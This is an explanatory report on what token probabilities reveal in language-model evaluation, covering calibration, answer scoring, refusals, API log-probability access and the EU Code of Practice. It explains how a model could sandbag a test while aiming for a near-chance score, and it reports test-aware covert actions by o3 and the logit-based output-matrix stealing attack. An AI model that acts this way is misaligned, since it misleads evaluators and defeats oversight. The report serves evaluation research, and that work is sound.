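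The damage to calibration depends on the training method. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. Fine-tuning on example replies still uses cross-entropy loss, and the version trained only that way was much better calibrated than one also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. But *BaseCal* (2026) found that several kinds of post-training all harmed the calibration of Olmo 2, an open model. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that a GLM-4 reasoning model trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had a lower calibration error than its base model on general-knowledge questions (12.0 points compared with 14.6). A different model trained only with reinforcement learning was 4.2 points worse than its non-reasoning counterpart.

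Raising the temperature can correct some of this overconfidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed an early assistant's calibration on several tests. The paper warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not repair.

### Why an assistant predicts ordinary text less well

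Suppose that when a question appears on a web page, a direct answer follows 40 percent of the time. Otherwise, the page continues with another question, an advertisement or something else. A base model that matches these frequencies has an average loss of 0.67 nats when predicting whether an answer comes next. An assistant that gives a direct answer a probability of 98 percent has an average loss of 2.36 nats. The assistant predicts web pages much less well, but it is far more likely to answer a user's question, which is what the user wants.

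Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, measured this effect on assistants built from the open base models Llama 2 and OLMo, using nine collections of text that included web pages, new scientific papers, news and chat transcripts. The assistants consistently had higher perplexity than their base models, even on the chat data. Further training on each collection did not close the gap.

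Overconfidence alone cannot explain the result. The researchers also tested the models on a version of Shannon's guessing game, which scores only the order of a model's guesses. On LAMBADA, the smaller Llama 2 base model made an average of 7.6 wrong guesses before reaching the right token, and its assistant version made 10.0. For the largest model, the figures were 6.2 and 8.6. Adjusting the temperature never changes the order of the candidates, so it could not have restored the base models' performance.

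The assistants had lower perplexity on their own writing than the base models had on theirs. The most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9 when an assistant continued its own text, compared with less than 0.7 for a base model. When Li and colleagues sampled 100 replies to the same prompt, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60 of them. The researchers suggest that these repeated passages serve as an outline that helps keep long replies coherent. They argue that some trade-off between predicting arbitrary text and acting towards a goal may be unavoidable, but they tested only a few models.

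This concentration also affects tasks that require variety. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a Llama 2 assistant, asked for a random number from 1 to 10, gave the number 5 a probability of over 60 percent. It also describes assistants that can correctly state that a biased coin lands heads 70 percent of the time but do not produce heads at that rate when they simulate it.

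An assistant can assign a low probability to a true statement and still give the right answer when asked. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) tested 95 models on 88,910 multiple-choice questions in two ways. One method turned each option into a separate statement and chose the one with the lowest perplexity. The other asked the model the original question. Accuracy on the statements rose slowly with model size, and post-training hardly changed it. Accuracy on the questions rose sharply with size, and it overtook accuracy on the statements at smaller sizes in assistants than in base models.

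The researchers conclude that post-training mainly improves how models use what they have learned when answering questions. The two methods differed because of the text being scored, since scoring the options alongside the original question gave results similar to asking for an answer. The study excluded reasoning models, so its comparison of the two methods does not cover them.

### When the first token disagrees with the written answer

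Evaluators often score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D at the start of the reply. An assistant may begin with a different word. Suppose it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.96, C 0.02, A 0.01, and B and D 0.005 each. The evaluator records C, but the model will probably write "Sure" and may then choose A.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token probabilities with written answers on six assistants. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the most probable letter differed from the written answer on 51.4 percent of MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 41.0 percent by written answers and 34.9 percent by first tokens. For Mixtral 8x7B, the mismatch was only 9.0 percent and the accuracies were nearly equal, at 66.3 and 65.9 percent. The two methods can therefore produce similar average accuracy while disagreeing on individual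 questions.

On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch between first-token and written answers ranged from 66.2 percent for the smallest Llama 2 model to 13.3 percent for the largest. Telling the models to start with a letter usually reduced the mismatch, but showing them an example could increase it. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token probabilities favoured C about 85 percent of the time. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were less sensitive than first tokens to changes in the prompt's wording.

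The problem persists in newer models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one model on 1,000 MMLU questions. The model scored 75.8 percent when the evaluator used a plain prompt with five worked examples and compared the probabilities of the options. It scored 21.1 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, when the evaluator added a chat template and compared the letters at the first position of the reply.

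Scoring a model by its token probabilities can also give a higher result than scoring its written answers. On a cybersecurity benchmark, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that Gemma 4 scored 86.6 percent by log-probabilities and 45.7 percent by written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2 and 85.9 percent. Switching methods would therefore reverse the two models' ranking.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how rescaling can hide a failure of this kind. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a prompt containing a multiple-choice question with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked how many of 100 readers would answer that question correctly if they had seen only a short note about the passage. The model had to reply with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. In 118 of 120 cases, its most probable first token was a letter, because it was about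 to answer the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

The evaluator's software still divided each number's probability by the sum of those probabilities and returned a normal-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating the reader's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Their AUC, the probability that a forecast ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one, was 0.49.

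The researchers then began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", which raised the AUC to 0.62. An earlier paper, *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), had found that starting the reply also made first-token scores more accurate on ordinary multiple-choice tests. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted options before rescaling. A low total is a warning, but it does not prove the score is useless. In another of their tests, the probabilities of "True" and "False" were tiny, yet their ratio was still a good indicator of which answers were correct.

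The probability of an answer's first token may also be only weakly related to the answer's quality. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made models begin their solutions to school mathematics problems with less likely tokens. The post-trained Gemma 4 31B gave the most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth most likely 0.0000003, but it solved about the same number of problems with either. The base model spread probability more evenly, and its success rate fell from 70 percent with the most likely token to 55 percent with the twentieth.

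### The probability of an answer after reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The probability of an answer y to a question x is then a sum over every reasoning text z that the model might write first:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this sum from the probability of the answer when the model writes no reasoning. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 5 percent if it has to answer immediately. If it reasons first, 80 percent of its reasoning paths lead to a point where the right answer has a probability of 0.99, and the other 20 percent to a point where it has a probability of 0.01. The total is:

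0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794

The loss on the answer is 3.0 nats without reasoning and 0.23 nats with it. An evaluator who scored the answer directly after the question would greatly underestimate the model. Scoring it after a single reasoning path would give a probability of either 99 percent or 1 percent, and neither is close to 79 percent.

A model's probability of giving an answer is a sum over every reasoning text that could come before it. The logits give the exact probability of each text and of the answer that follows it, but there are too many texts to add up. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 tokens. Evaluators therefore estimate the sum by having the model write a number of reasoning texts and averaging the probability of the answer after each one. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025)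 expresses the sum as an average over reasoning that the model generates.

In the example, an estimate using the logits from 100 samples would have a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for counting how many of the final answers were right. The logits add almost nothing because the model has usually settled on an answer by the time it finishes reasoning. They help more when the right answer has a similar, small probability after every reasoning path, because one sample is then enough to measure it. If the right answer depends on a rare line of reasoning, the evaluator has to sample that reasoning first. *HyPER* (2026) notes that estimates for rare answers are unstable because almost every sample contributes nothing.

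Evaluators also have to average probabilities, not losses. In the example, the average loss over the reasoning paths is 0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 4.605 = 0.93 nats, which corresponds to a probability of only 39 percent. The estimate depends on the sampling settings too. A lower temperature changes how often each reasoning path occurs, so an estimate applies only to the temperature at which the paths were sampled.

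The same method can track an answer's probability as the reasoning develops. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* takes part of a reasoning text, samples many completions, and counts the final answers, with a separate category for completions that contain no readable answer. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) explains majority voting in similar terms. Repeated samples estimate which answers many plausible reasoning paths support, and the single most likely transcript may not contain the most likely answer.

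Even when a model answers without reasoning first, the probability of an answer can be a sum over different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" for the capital of France. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models that answered directly were usually well calibrated.

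Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer to a school-level problem was almost always right, but its share of the 50 replies was much lower than its accuracy. The researchers' theory predicts that reasoning can disturb calibration, because a model can adjust its confidence from the first token onwards only if it can predict its own final answer. On hard problems, it can't do that until it has worked through the steps.

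The usefulness of token probabilities therefore depends on where in a response an evaluator reads them. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one Qwen model in different ways and measured how concentrated each version's token probabilities were. Before reasoning, the version trained with reinforcement learning tended to be more confident on problems it would fail, with an average AUC of 0.32. When confidence was measured after reasoning, taking a majority vote among only the most confident tenth of its solutions raised accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 percent. The same filter lowered accuracy for versions trained by imitating a stronger model.

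*BaseCal* proposes using the base model to score an assistant's answers, because the assistant itself is poorly calibrated. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that this worked poorly for five Qwen3 reasoning models, whether or not the base model saw the reasoning. Agreement among repeated samples predicted correctness better. The paper suggests that long reasoning texts may be too unlike the base model's training data for its probabilities to be informative.

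### Refusal, ability and inclination

Developers also train assistants to refuse some requests, which lowers the probability of an answer even if the model could give it. Suppose an assistant refuses a question 99.9 percent of the time and is right in 90 percent of the cases where it answers. The probability of the right answer is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, and the loss is 7.0 nats. Without refusals, the probability would be 0.9 and the loss 0.1 nats, so refusals account for the entire difference of 6.9 nats. A model that couldn't answer the question, but gave the right answer by chance once in about 1,100 attempts, would have the same loss.

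A model's ability is what it can do under conditions that bring out its best performance, and its inclination is what it tends to do in a given situation. Token probabilities measure inclination directly, but they are evidence of ability only to the extent that the model is inclined to use it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 report shows an early version giving steps for making a dangerous chemical and the version released in March 2023 refusing the same request. OpenAI acknowledged that some prompts could still get around the refusals, so a refusal did not prove that the model had lost the knowledge.

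Base models can also give a false answer a high probability, because they imitate text, including text that repeats common misconceptions. This can happen even if further training could easily bring out the true answer. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but post-training improved GPT-4's score considerably.

Refusals can also affect scores on harmless tests. Wang and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 2 assistant refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject. It got no questions right when graded on its written answers, although its first-token probabilities still produced a score. Hu and colleagues describe excessive refusal as a calibration error in which a model overestimates the probability that a request is harmful. A word such as "kill" can trigger a refusal even in a safe context.

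If refusals are easy to identify, an evaluator can remove them from the calculation. In the example, dividing 0.0009 by the 0.001 probability of answering recovers 0.9. Writing the start of the model's reply can have a similar effect. Both methods assume that the rare or forced answers show how the model would answer if it did not tend to refuse, which may not be true. The few answers that are not refusals may be unusually vague, or the model may start to answer and then stop.

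Evaluators therefore ask developers for versions without refusal training. A test of the public version could miss abilities that someone could reach by bypassing the refusals or removing them with further training. The public version still needs testing, because its refusals affect how easily an ordinary user could misuse it. Comparing the two helps separate what the model can do from how well its safeguards work.

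Deliberate underperformance would be harder to correct for. A model that detected a test and deliberately failed it might give a wrong option a probability of 0.98 and the right one 0.02. Its loss on the right answer would be 3.9 nats, the same as if the error were genuine. Removing refusals would not help, because the model would appear to be answering normally. A score far below chance could reveal that the model had identified the right answers, but it could avoid this sign by aiming for a score close to chance.

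## Outside access to token probabilities, from the GPT-3 interface to the EU Code of Practice

Anyone can read every logit of an open-weight model, because its developer has published the parameters. But outsiders can use most of the strongest models only through an API (application programming interface), an online service that takes a prompt and returns what the developer chooses to share. In 2020, OpenAI's API could give customers token probabilities for their own documents, but by 2026 some leading models returned only text.

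### Four forms of access

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, treat logits and probabilities as one kind of access but note that an interface can provide them in several ways. These determine what an evaluator can compute:

| Form of access | What the interface returns | What the evaluator can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | A score for every token in the vocabulary at each position | The whole distribution, including the probability of very unlikely tokens |
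| Top log-probabilities | The few most likely tokens at each position of the model's reply | How the likely alternatives compare |
| Chosen-token log-probabilities | One number for each token the model wrote | The model's confidence in its own wording |
| Scoring of supplied text | One number for each token of a text the evaluator sent | The loss and perplexity on that text, or the probability of a given answer |

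A full set of log-probabilities is as useful to an evaluator as a full set of logits, because the softmax function depends only on the differences between logits.

An evaluator needs the last form to measure perplexity on a corpus of their own, such as 1,000 new court judgments. Chosen-token log-probabilities cover only text the model generated, and assistants assign high probability to their own writing even when they predict other people's writing badly.

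A list of top log-probabilities only partly solves this. The evaluator could send each judgment up to a certain word, ask for the next token, and look up the true one in the list, but it is often missing. If the last of 20 listed tokens has a probability of 0.002, a missing token has at most that probability, so its surprisal is at least 6.2 nats and could be far higher. Leaving out such tokens would remove the model's worst predictions and make its perplexity much too low.

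Full logits solve that problem, but if an interface returned them only for the next token, scoring a 1,000-token document would take 1,000 requests. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the interface would return 100 million numbers. A chat interface also places the document inside a user's message, so the model predicts the start of a reply instead of the document's next token.

### What OpenAI's interface returned

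OpenAI opened its GPT-3 interface in June 2020. Customers could submit a text and get it back with the log-probability of each token, so they could calculate perplexity on any document that fit in the context window. Researchers could therefore run the same tests on GPT-3 as on models they had downloaded.

The chat interface that OpenAI opened to developers in March 2023 returned no log-probabilities at first. OpenAI added them at the end of that year, but only for tokens the model generated. For GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a newer model that still used the older interface, OpenAI no longer let customers get log-probabilities for their own text by having the interface repeat it. In January 2024, OpenAI retired the original GPT-3 models.

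In August 2023, OpenAI's interface showed up to five of the most likely tokens at each position, as Bucknall and Trager record. By October 2026, the limit had risen to 20, according to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for OpenAI's chat interface. Customers can now see more alternatives for each token in the model's reply, but the page lists no setting for scoring supplied text, so they can no longer measure the model's loss on a document.

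According to the same page, newer reasoning models may not support every setting. Users posted test results in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. GPT-5 models rejected requests for log-probabilities with a message that reasoning models do not support them. GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of each chosen token in the posted requests, which had reasoning switched off. One user's requests for two or more alternative tokens worked on GPT-5.1 but caused server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Another user later obtained 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but none from its smaller version.

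These errors may be faults rather than policy, since OpenAI has separate messages for requests it does not allow, but the effect on an evaluator is similar. Switching reasoning off also changes the model under test. If an answer followed hidden reasoning, its log-probabilities would cover only that one reasoning path.

### Google's introduction and withdrawal of log-probabilities

Google's interface returned no token probabilities in August 2023. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses. The feature showed the log-probability of the chosen token and those of its top alternatives. The announcement described the model's reasoning as "no longer a black box", which is an overstatement because log-probabilities show which other words the model might have written, but not why it preferred one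 of them.

Access to log-probabilities from Google's models was uneven even before Google withdrew it from newer ones. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reported reaching a daily limit after three requests. Later, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user found that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had stopped returning log-probabilities, which they had previously returned without trouble.

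On the same forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether the omission was a bug or a deliberate decision. The reply was that the service was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models", with no reason given. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs.

The latest evidence for each provider is:

| Model or service | Date | Log-probabilities returned |
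|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chat interface | October 2026 | Chosen token and up to 20 alternatives, where the model supports it |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2026 | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off | 2026 | Chosen token, with alternatives only some of the time |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | August 2026 | Chosen token and top alternatives |
| Google, Gemini 3 series | August 2026 | None |
| Anthropic | August 2023 | None |
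| Open-weight models run by the evaluator | Any time | Every logit, for any text |

The rows for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are based on forum posts, which are weaker evidence than official documentation. The posts still show how quickly access can change. A researcher who built a test on Gemini 3 Pro's log-probabilities could not have repeated it a few months later.

### Why logits reveal a model's width

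Companies have a technical reason to be careful. In the last step of its computation, a language model turns an internal vector h into logits z by multiplying it by a fixed matrix W:

z = W h

The vector has d numbers, where d is the model's width. The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but a width of only a few thousand, so for a fixed matrix, a few thousand numbers determine all 100,000 logits.

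A model with four tokens and a width of 2 shows the effect. Suppose the rows of W are (1, 0) for "kettle", (0, 1) for "bath", (1, 1) for "glass" and (2, −1) for "sink". Three prompts might give:

| Internal vector | kettle | bath | glass | sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The third row of logits is the sum of the first two, and every further row is a combination of those two. For every prompt, the logit for "glass" equals the sum of the logits for "kettle" and "bath". Someone who saw only the logits could conclude that the model's width is 2. In general, the number of independent rows cannot exceed the width, and with enough prompts the two are normally equal. Log-probabilities contain almost the same information, because normalising subtracts the same constant from every logit in a row, which adds at most one to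 the number of independent rows.

The logits also reveal the matrix itself, except for an unknown change of coordinates. If A is any invertible d × d matrix, then W h = (W A)(A⁻¹ h). W with the vector h therefore gives the same logits as W A with the vector A⁻¹ h, and an observer cannot tell which pair the model uses.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that this worked on commercial models with ordinary customer access. For less than $20 in queries, they recovered the whole output matrix of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models, up to such a change of coordinates, and confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

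Those interfaces returned only a few log-probabilities at a time, so limiting the list had not been enough to protect the output matrix. But that matrix is only one layer, and the attack did not recover the layers that compute the internal vector. Width alone also does not determine a model's size, because a standard transformer has roughly 12 × (number of layers) × d² parameters outside its vocabulary tables, where d is the width. A model with a width of 2,048 would have about 1.2 billion such parameters with 24 layers and 2.4 billion with 48.

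Developers may still want to keep the width secret. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's size. Bucknall and Trager suggest that disclosing even a model's size can encourage imitation, because it gives other developers a target. They also warn that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a text, could approximately infer its weights. That risk is more serious than exposing one matrix, but it requires much deeper access than a list of log-probabilities.

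### Whether probabilities help rivals copy a model

A second concern is distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another. Text gives the developer only one token drawn from the original model's distribution at each position, while access to probabilities also shows how likely the alternatives were.

Suppose a model gives "bath" a probability of 0.245 as the next token. A rival who saw only text would have to repeat the prompt 100 times to estimate this probability with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, while a single response with log-probabilities would give it exactly. Full distributions can therefore make each query more useful for training.

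Withholding token probabilities may raise the cost of copying a model, but how much this protects a company is less clear, because rivals can still train on the replies it sells. Bucknall and Trager cite Vicuna, Koala and Alpaca, three models from 2023 whose developers cheaply improved an existing model by training it on replies from a more capable one. They conclude that even basic sampling can contribute substantially to the spread of capabilities.

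The two concerns also apply differently to customers and evaluators. A public interface serves many people the developer does not know, and any of them could collect log-probabilities at scale. An external evaluator is a known organisation that can sign a contract, use a separate account and accept limits on its queries.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, accept that an evaluator could leak proprietary information or use log-probabilities to work out a model's architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. But they consider leaks unlikely and think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably reduce the risks. Both their view and the opposing view, that probabilities are too sensitive to share, are judgements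 rather than measurements.

### What researchers used in 2023

Bucknall and Trager tried to establish how much access safety research needs. They classified 66 papers by the access each had used and interviewed 12 AI researchers. The papers came from five AI companies and research organisations and from later work that cited them:

| Research area | Papers | Company's own model | Commercial interface | Open models | Mixed |
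|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Nearly all the papers sampled text from a model. Evaluation papers usually needed little more than that and access to several related models. Robustness papers, which study how models cope with unusual or hostile inputs, used logits and probabilities noticeably more often. Interpretability papers, which study how models work internally, needed the deepest access.

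The interviews supported this. One researcher said there was "still lots of low-hanging fruit" in testing models purely by their inputs and outputs. Basic sampling was therefore enough for many of the evaluations researchers were doing in 2023. Although the report recommends providing logits, this is evidence that evaluations without them can still be useful.

However, counting published papers is an imperfect guide to what researchers need, because it misses projects that researchers did not pursue for lack of access. Only one of the 18 papers by academics used a model to which the researchers had internal access, compared with 26 of the 37 papers by researchers at companies. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all of them mainly academics, said that access could determine whether they pursued a project.

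Cost limited their work as well. A doctoral student who developed evaluation methods said that experiments through an interface could become expensive, especially when the results had to be statistically significant. Log-probabilities can reduce the number of samples some tests require.

The interviewees also expected that as models became more capable, evaluators would have to look for a wider range of bad behaviour and might need to understand how a model worked as well as what it wrote. The survey covers papers collected in April 2023, before reasoning models became common, so it cannot show whether sampling is still enough.

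Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers create separate research interfaces. These would return logits, which researchers need to calculate loss and perplexity, and let researchers change how the model samples tokens. They would also keep old model versions available, allow fine-tuning (further training on the researcher's own data), and show which model a researcher was using. Bucknall and Trager left out access to weights and activations because these were sensitive and the methods that used them were immature.

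Casper and colleagues (2024) made a stronger case for access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Nobody can test every possible input, so a model may pass every test and still fail on an untried prompt. The paper argues that access to a model's internals lets evaluators search for such failures more efficiently, examine the computation behind an answer, and use fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities. It places log-probabilities in an intermediate grey-box category because they give some information about the model's internal state without exposing its weights.

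Much of this argument concerns activations, gradients and fine-tuning. Unlike logits alone, gradients show how the output would change if the input or parameters changed slightly, so they can guide a search for harmful prompts. The case for white-box access is therefore only partly a case for access to token probabilities, and evidence that one kind of access is useful does not automatically support the other.

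### Logits in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union addressed evaluators' access in a code of practice in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page on the code, describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while others have to demonstrate compliance in other ways. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

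That chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Its Appendix 3.4 (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025) commits signatories to give model evaluation teams "adequate access". This includes, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients, "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)" and the model's written reasoning. It also includes access to the model version with the fewest safety measures, such as one without refusal training. The appendix gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

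Appendix 3.5 extends the same commitment to independent external evaluators. A signatory can go without them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that already counts as safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. External evaluators need relevant expertise and suitable security, and must agree to protect confidential information they receive.

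The chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing "the minimum required by the term referred to", which on its own would make access to logits compulsory. But the words "as appropriate" make it depend on the risk and the method of evaluation. A company could reasonably argue that testing whether an assistant can guide someone through a laboratory procedure does not require logits. That argument would be harder to defend if the evaluator wanted to measure loss on a specialised text.

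The Code also does not specify whether evaluators should receive logits for text the model generates or for text they supply. The phrase "other forms of raw model outputs" could cover log-probabilities, but if a signatory provided only the highest few for each generated token, an outside evaluator still could not calculate perplexity on a chosen corpus.

Other parts of the chapter, however, require signatories to weigh the security risks of deeper access and to protect their unreleased parameters. The suggested measures include limiting how much an interface can output, which would make it harder to collect logits in bulk. The chapter therefore calls for access that allows a sound evaluation but can't be used to extract the model.

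The AI Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This includes the power to request information and access to models.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues tried to make "appropriate" more concrete. The Code recognises three standards of practice, and the paper proposes a level of access for each. Every level includes the access from the one before:

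| Level | Access to the model | Corresponding standard | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text, written reasoning, versions without refusal training, earlier versions from training, and the option to switch off safety filters | Best practice | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| 2 | Log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, and responses from safety filters | State of the art | Large increases in capability |
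| 3 | Full logits, activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function | More innovative practice | Release decisions that depend on the evaluation |

The levels also set requirements for information about the model and for time. The first two require at least 20 business days, and the third requires more. The paper is not fully consistent about logits. Its general classification groups them with log-probabilities as grey-box access, but it lists log-probabilities at Level 2 and full logits at Level 3.

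The paper defines log-probabilities as those of "output tokens", meaning text the model wrote. An evaluator with exactly the access described at Level 2 could therefore study the model's confidence in its own replies, but could not necessarily compute the perplexity of a supplied document. Scoring a document can return just one number per token, far less than the full logits at Level 3, so a company could add scoring to Level 2 without providing everything in Level 3.

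Charnock and colleagues think Level 2 access is clearly feasible for leading companies. They point out that companies have previously offered fine-tuning, control over sampling and log-probabilities to at least some users. For log-probabilities, they cite OpenAI's interface in 2023. Google later stopped returning log-probabilities for Gemini 3, which weakens the claim that offering them is established practice but does not show that providing them to a few evaluators would be difficult.

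The levels are the researchers' interpretation, and the Commission has not adopted them in the Code. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public information and that companies may give evaluators more access than they disclose. Stephen Casper co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 paper on black-box audits, which he led, so the two are not independent arguments for deeper access.

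### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Public accounts suggest that most external evaluators worked at or below Level 1. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators could often only send prompts and read replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. No leading company appeared to have given an outside evaluator more than 20 business days.

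Some evaluators received more access in particular areas. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters worked and the scores they produced, which helped both look for weaknesses. METR, an independent evaluation group, saw a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI told it that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

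None of these examples involved scoring supplied text, and Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators testing white-box methods on a closed model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight companies with the Code's two appendices. Meta and three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, are among the eight but do not appear on the Commission's list of signatories.

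In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, written with the evaluation institute AVERI, argued that black-box tests were becoming unreliable for one kind of risk because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves better in a test than in use, its test replies are poor evidence of how it will behave later.

The article describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when they removed passages in which the model considered whether it was in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such passages. Both changes suggest that the model's belief about being tested affected its behaviour. Ordinary customers could not have run the experiment because they cannot edit a model's hidden reasoning.

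Anthropic's own staff examined the internal activations of the company's Mythos Preview model and found signs that the model recognised a test in 6.5 percent of cases, although it said so in only 0.8 percent. An outside evaluator who had only the model's replies and reasoning would have missed most of those cases.

Apollo therefore asks for raw reasoning, fine-tuning, models with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and activations as a minimum. It also wants evaluators to be able to suppress a model's awareness of a test if the developer can. The list doesn't include logits, which the article mentions only when it describes the Code. The article's evidence supports access to activations and editable reasoning much more directly than access to token probabilities. Apollo carries out such evaluations for developers, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

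Another of its proposals could still cover logits. Apollo argues that if a company's own evaluators rely on a form of access, outside evaluators should get something equivalent unless the company can show that the outsiders do not need it. Under that rule, a developer that used loss on specialised text in its own safety assessment would have to let outsiders measure it too.

### Proposals for secure access

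A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and give an evaluator logits through a restricted interface. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of every action, confidentiality agreements and access only to what a test requires. For more sensitive work, evaluators could visit the company's premises. These measures take staff time, and companies may have few people with the right experience.

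Bucknall and Trager propose giving deeper access to researchers who have established more trust and having an independent board decide on each project. They acknowledge that this would require fair rules for who qualifies. A separate organisation could also act as an intermediary between developers and researchers. In another approach, which they attribute to the software organisation OpenMined, an evaluator writes the test using mock data and a stand-in for the model, then runs the finished code remotely on the real model.

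That approach would suit loss measurements well. The evaluator could supply a corpus and receive the average loss on each long document, without the log-probability of every token. For a 1,000-token document and a vocabulary of 100,000, this would replace 100 million logits with one number. Some risk would remain, because someone could submit many slightly different texts and compare the averages, so the developer would still need to limit the number and type of requests. Returning only averages would also hide the individual predictions that an evaluator might need to explain an unusual result.

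Evaluators also need to keep some material confidential. A confidential test loses its value if the developer can add it to the training data, and a text about weapons may be too hazardous to share freely. Signatories to the European Commission's Code commit not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluator's express permission.

Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could enforce such promises technically. Enclaves are protected areas of a computer that hide data even from the machine's operator, and zero-knowledge proofs let one party prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data involved. Charnock and colleagues caution that these methods must become more efficient before evaluators can use them reliably on very large models, and that current enclaves require all parties to be online at once. *Secure Third-Party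 Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, uses a matrix of access and risk in which the precautions can depend on what the evaluator needs to see.

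## What evaluators can measure with token probabilities and not with sampled text

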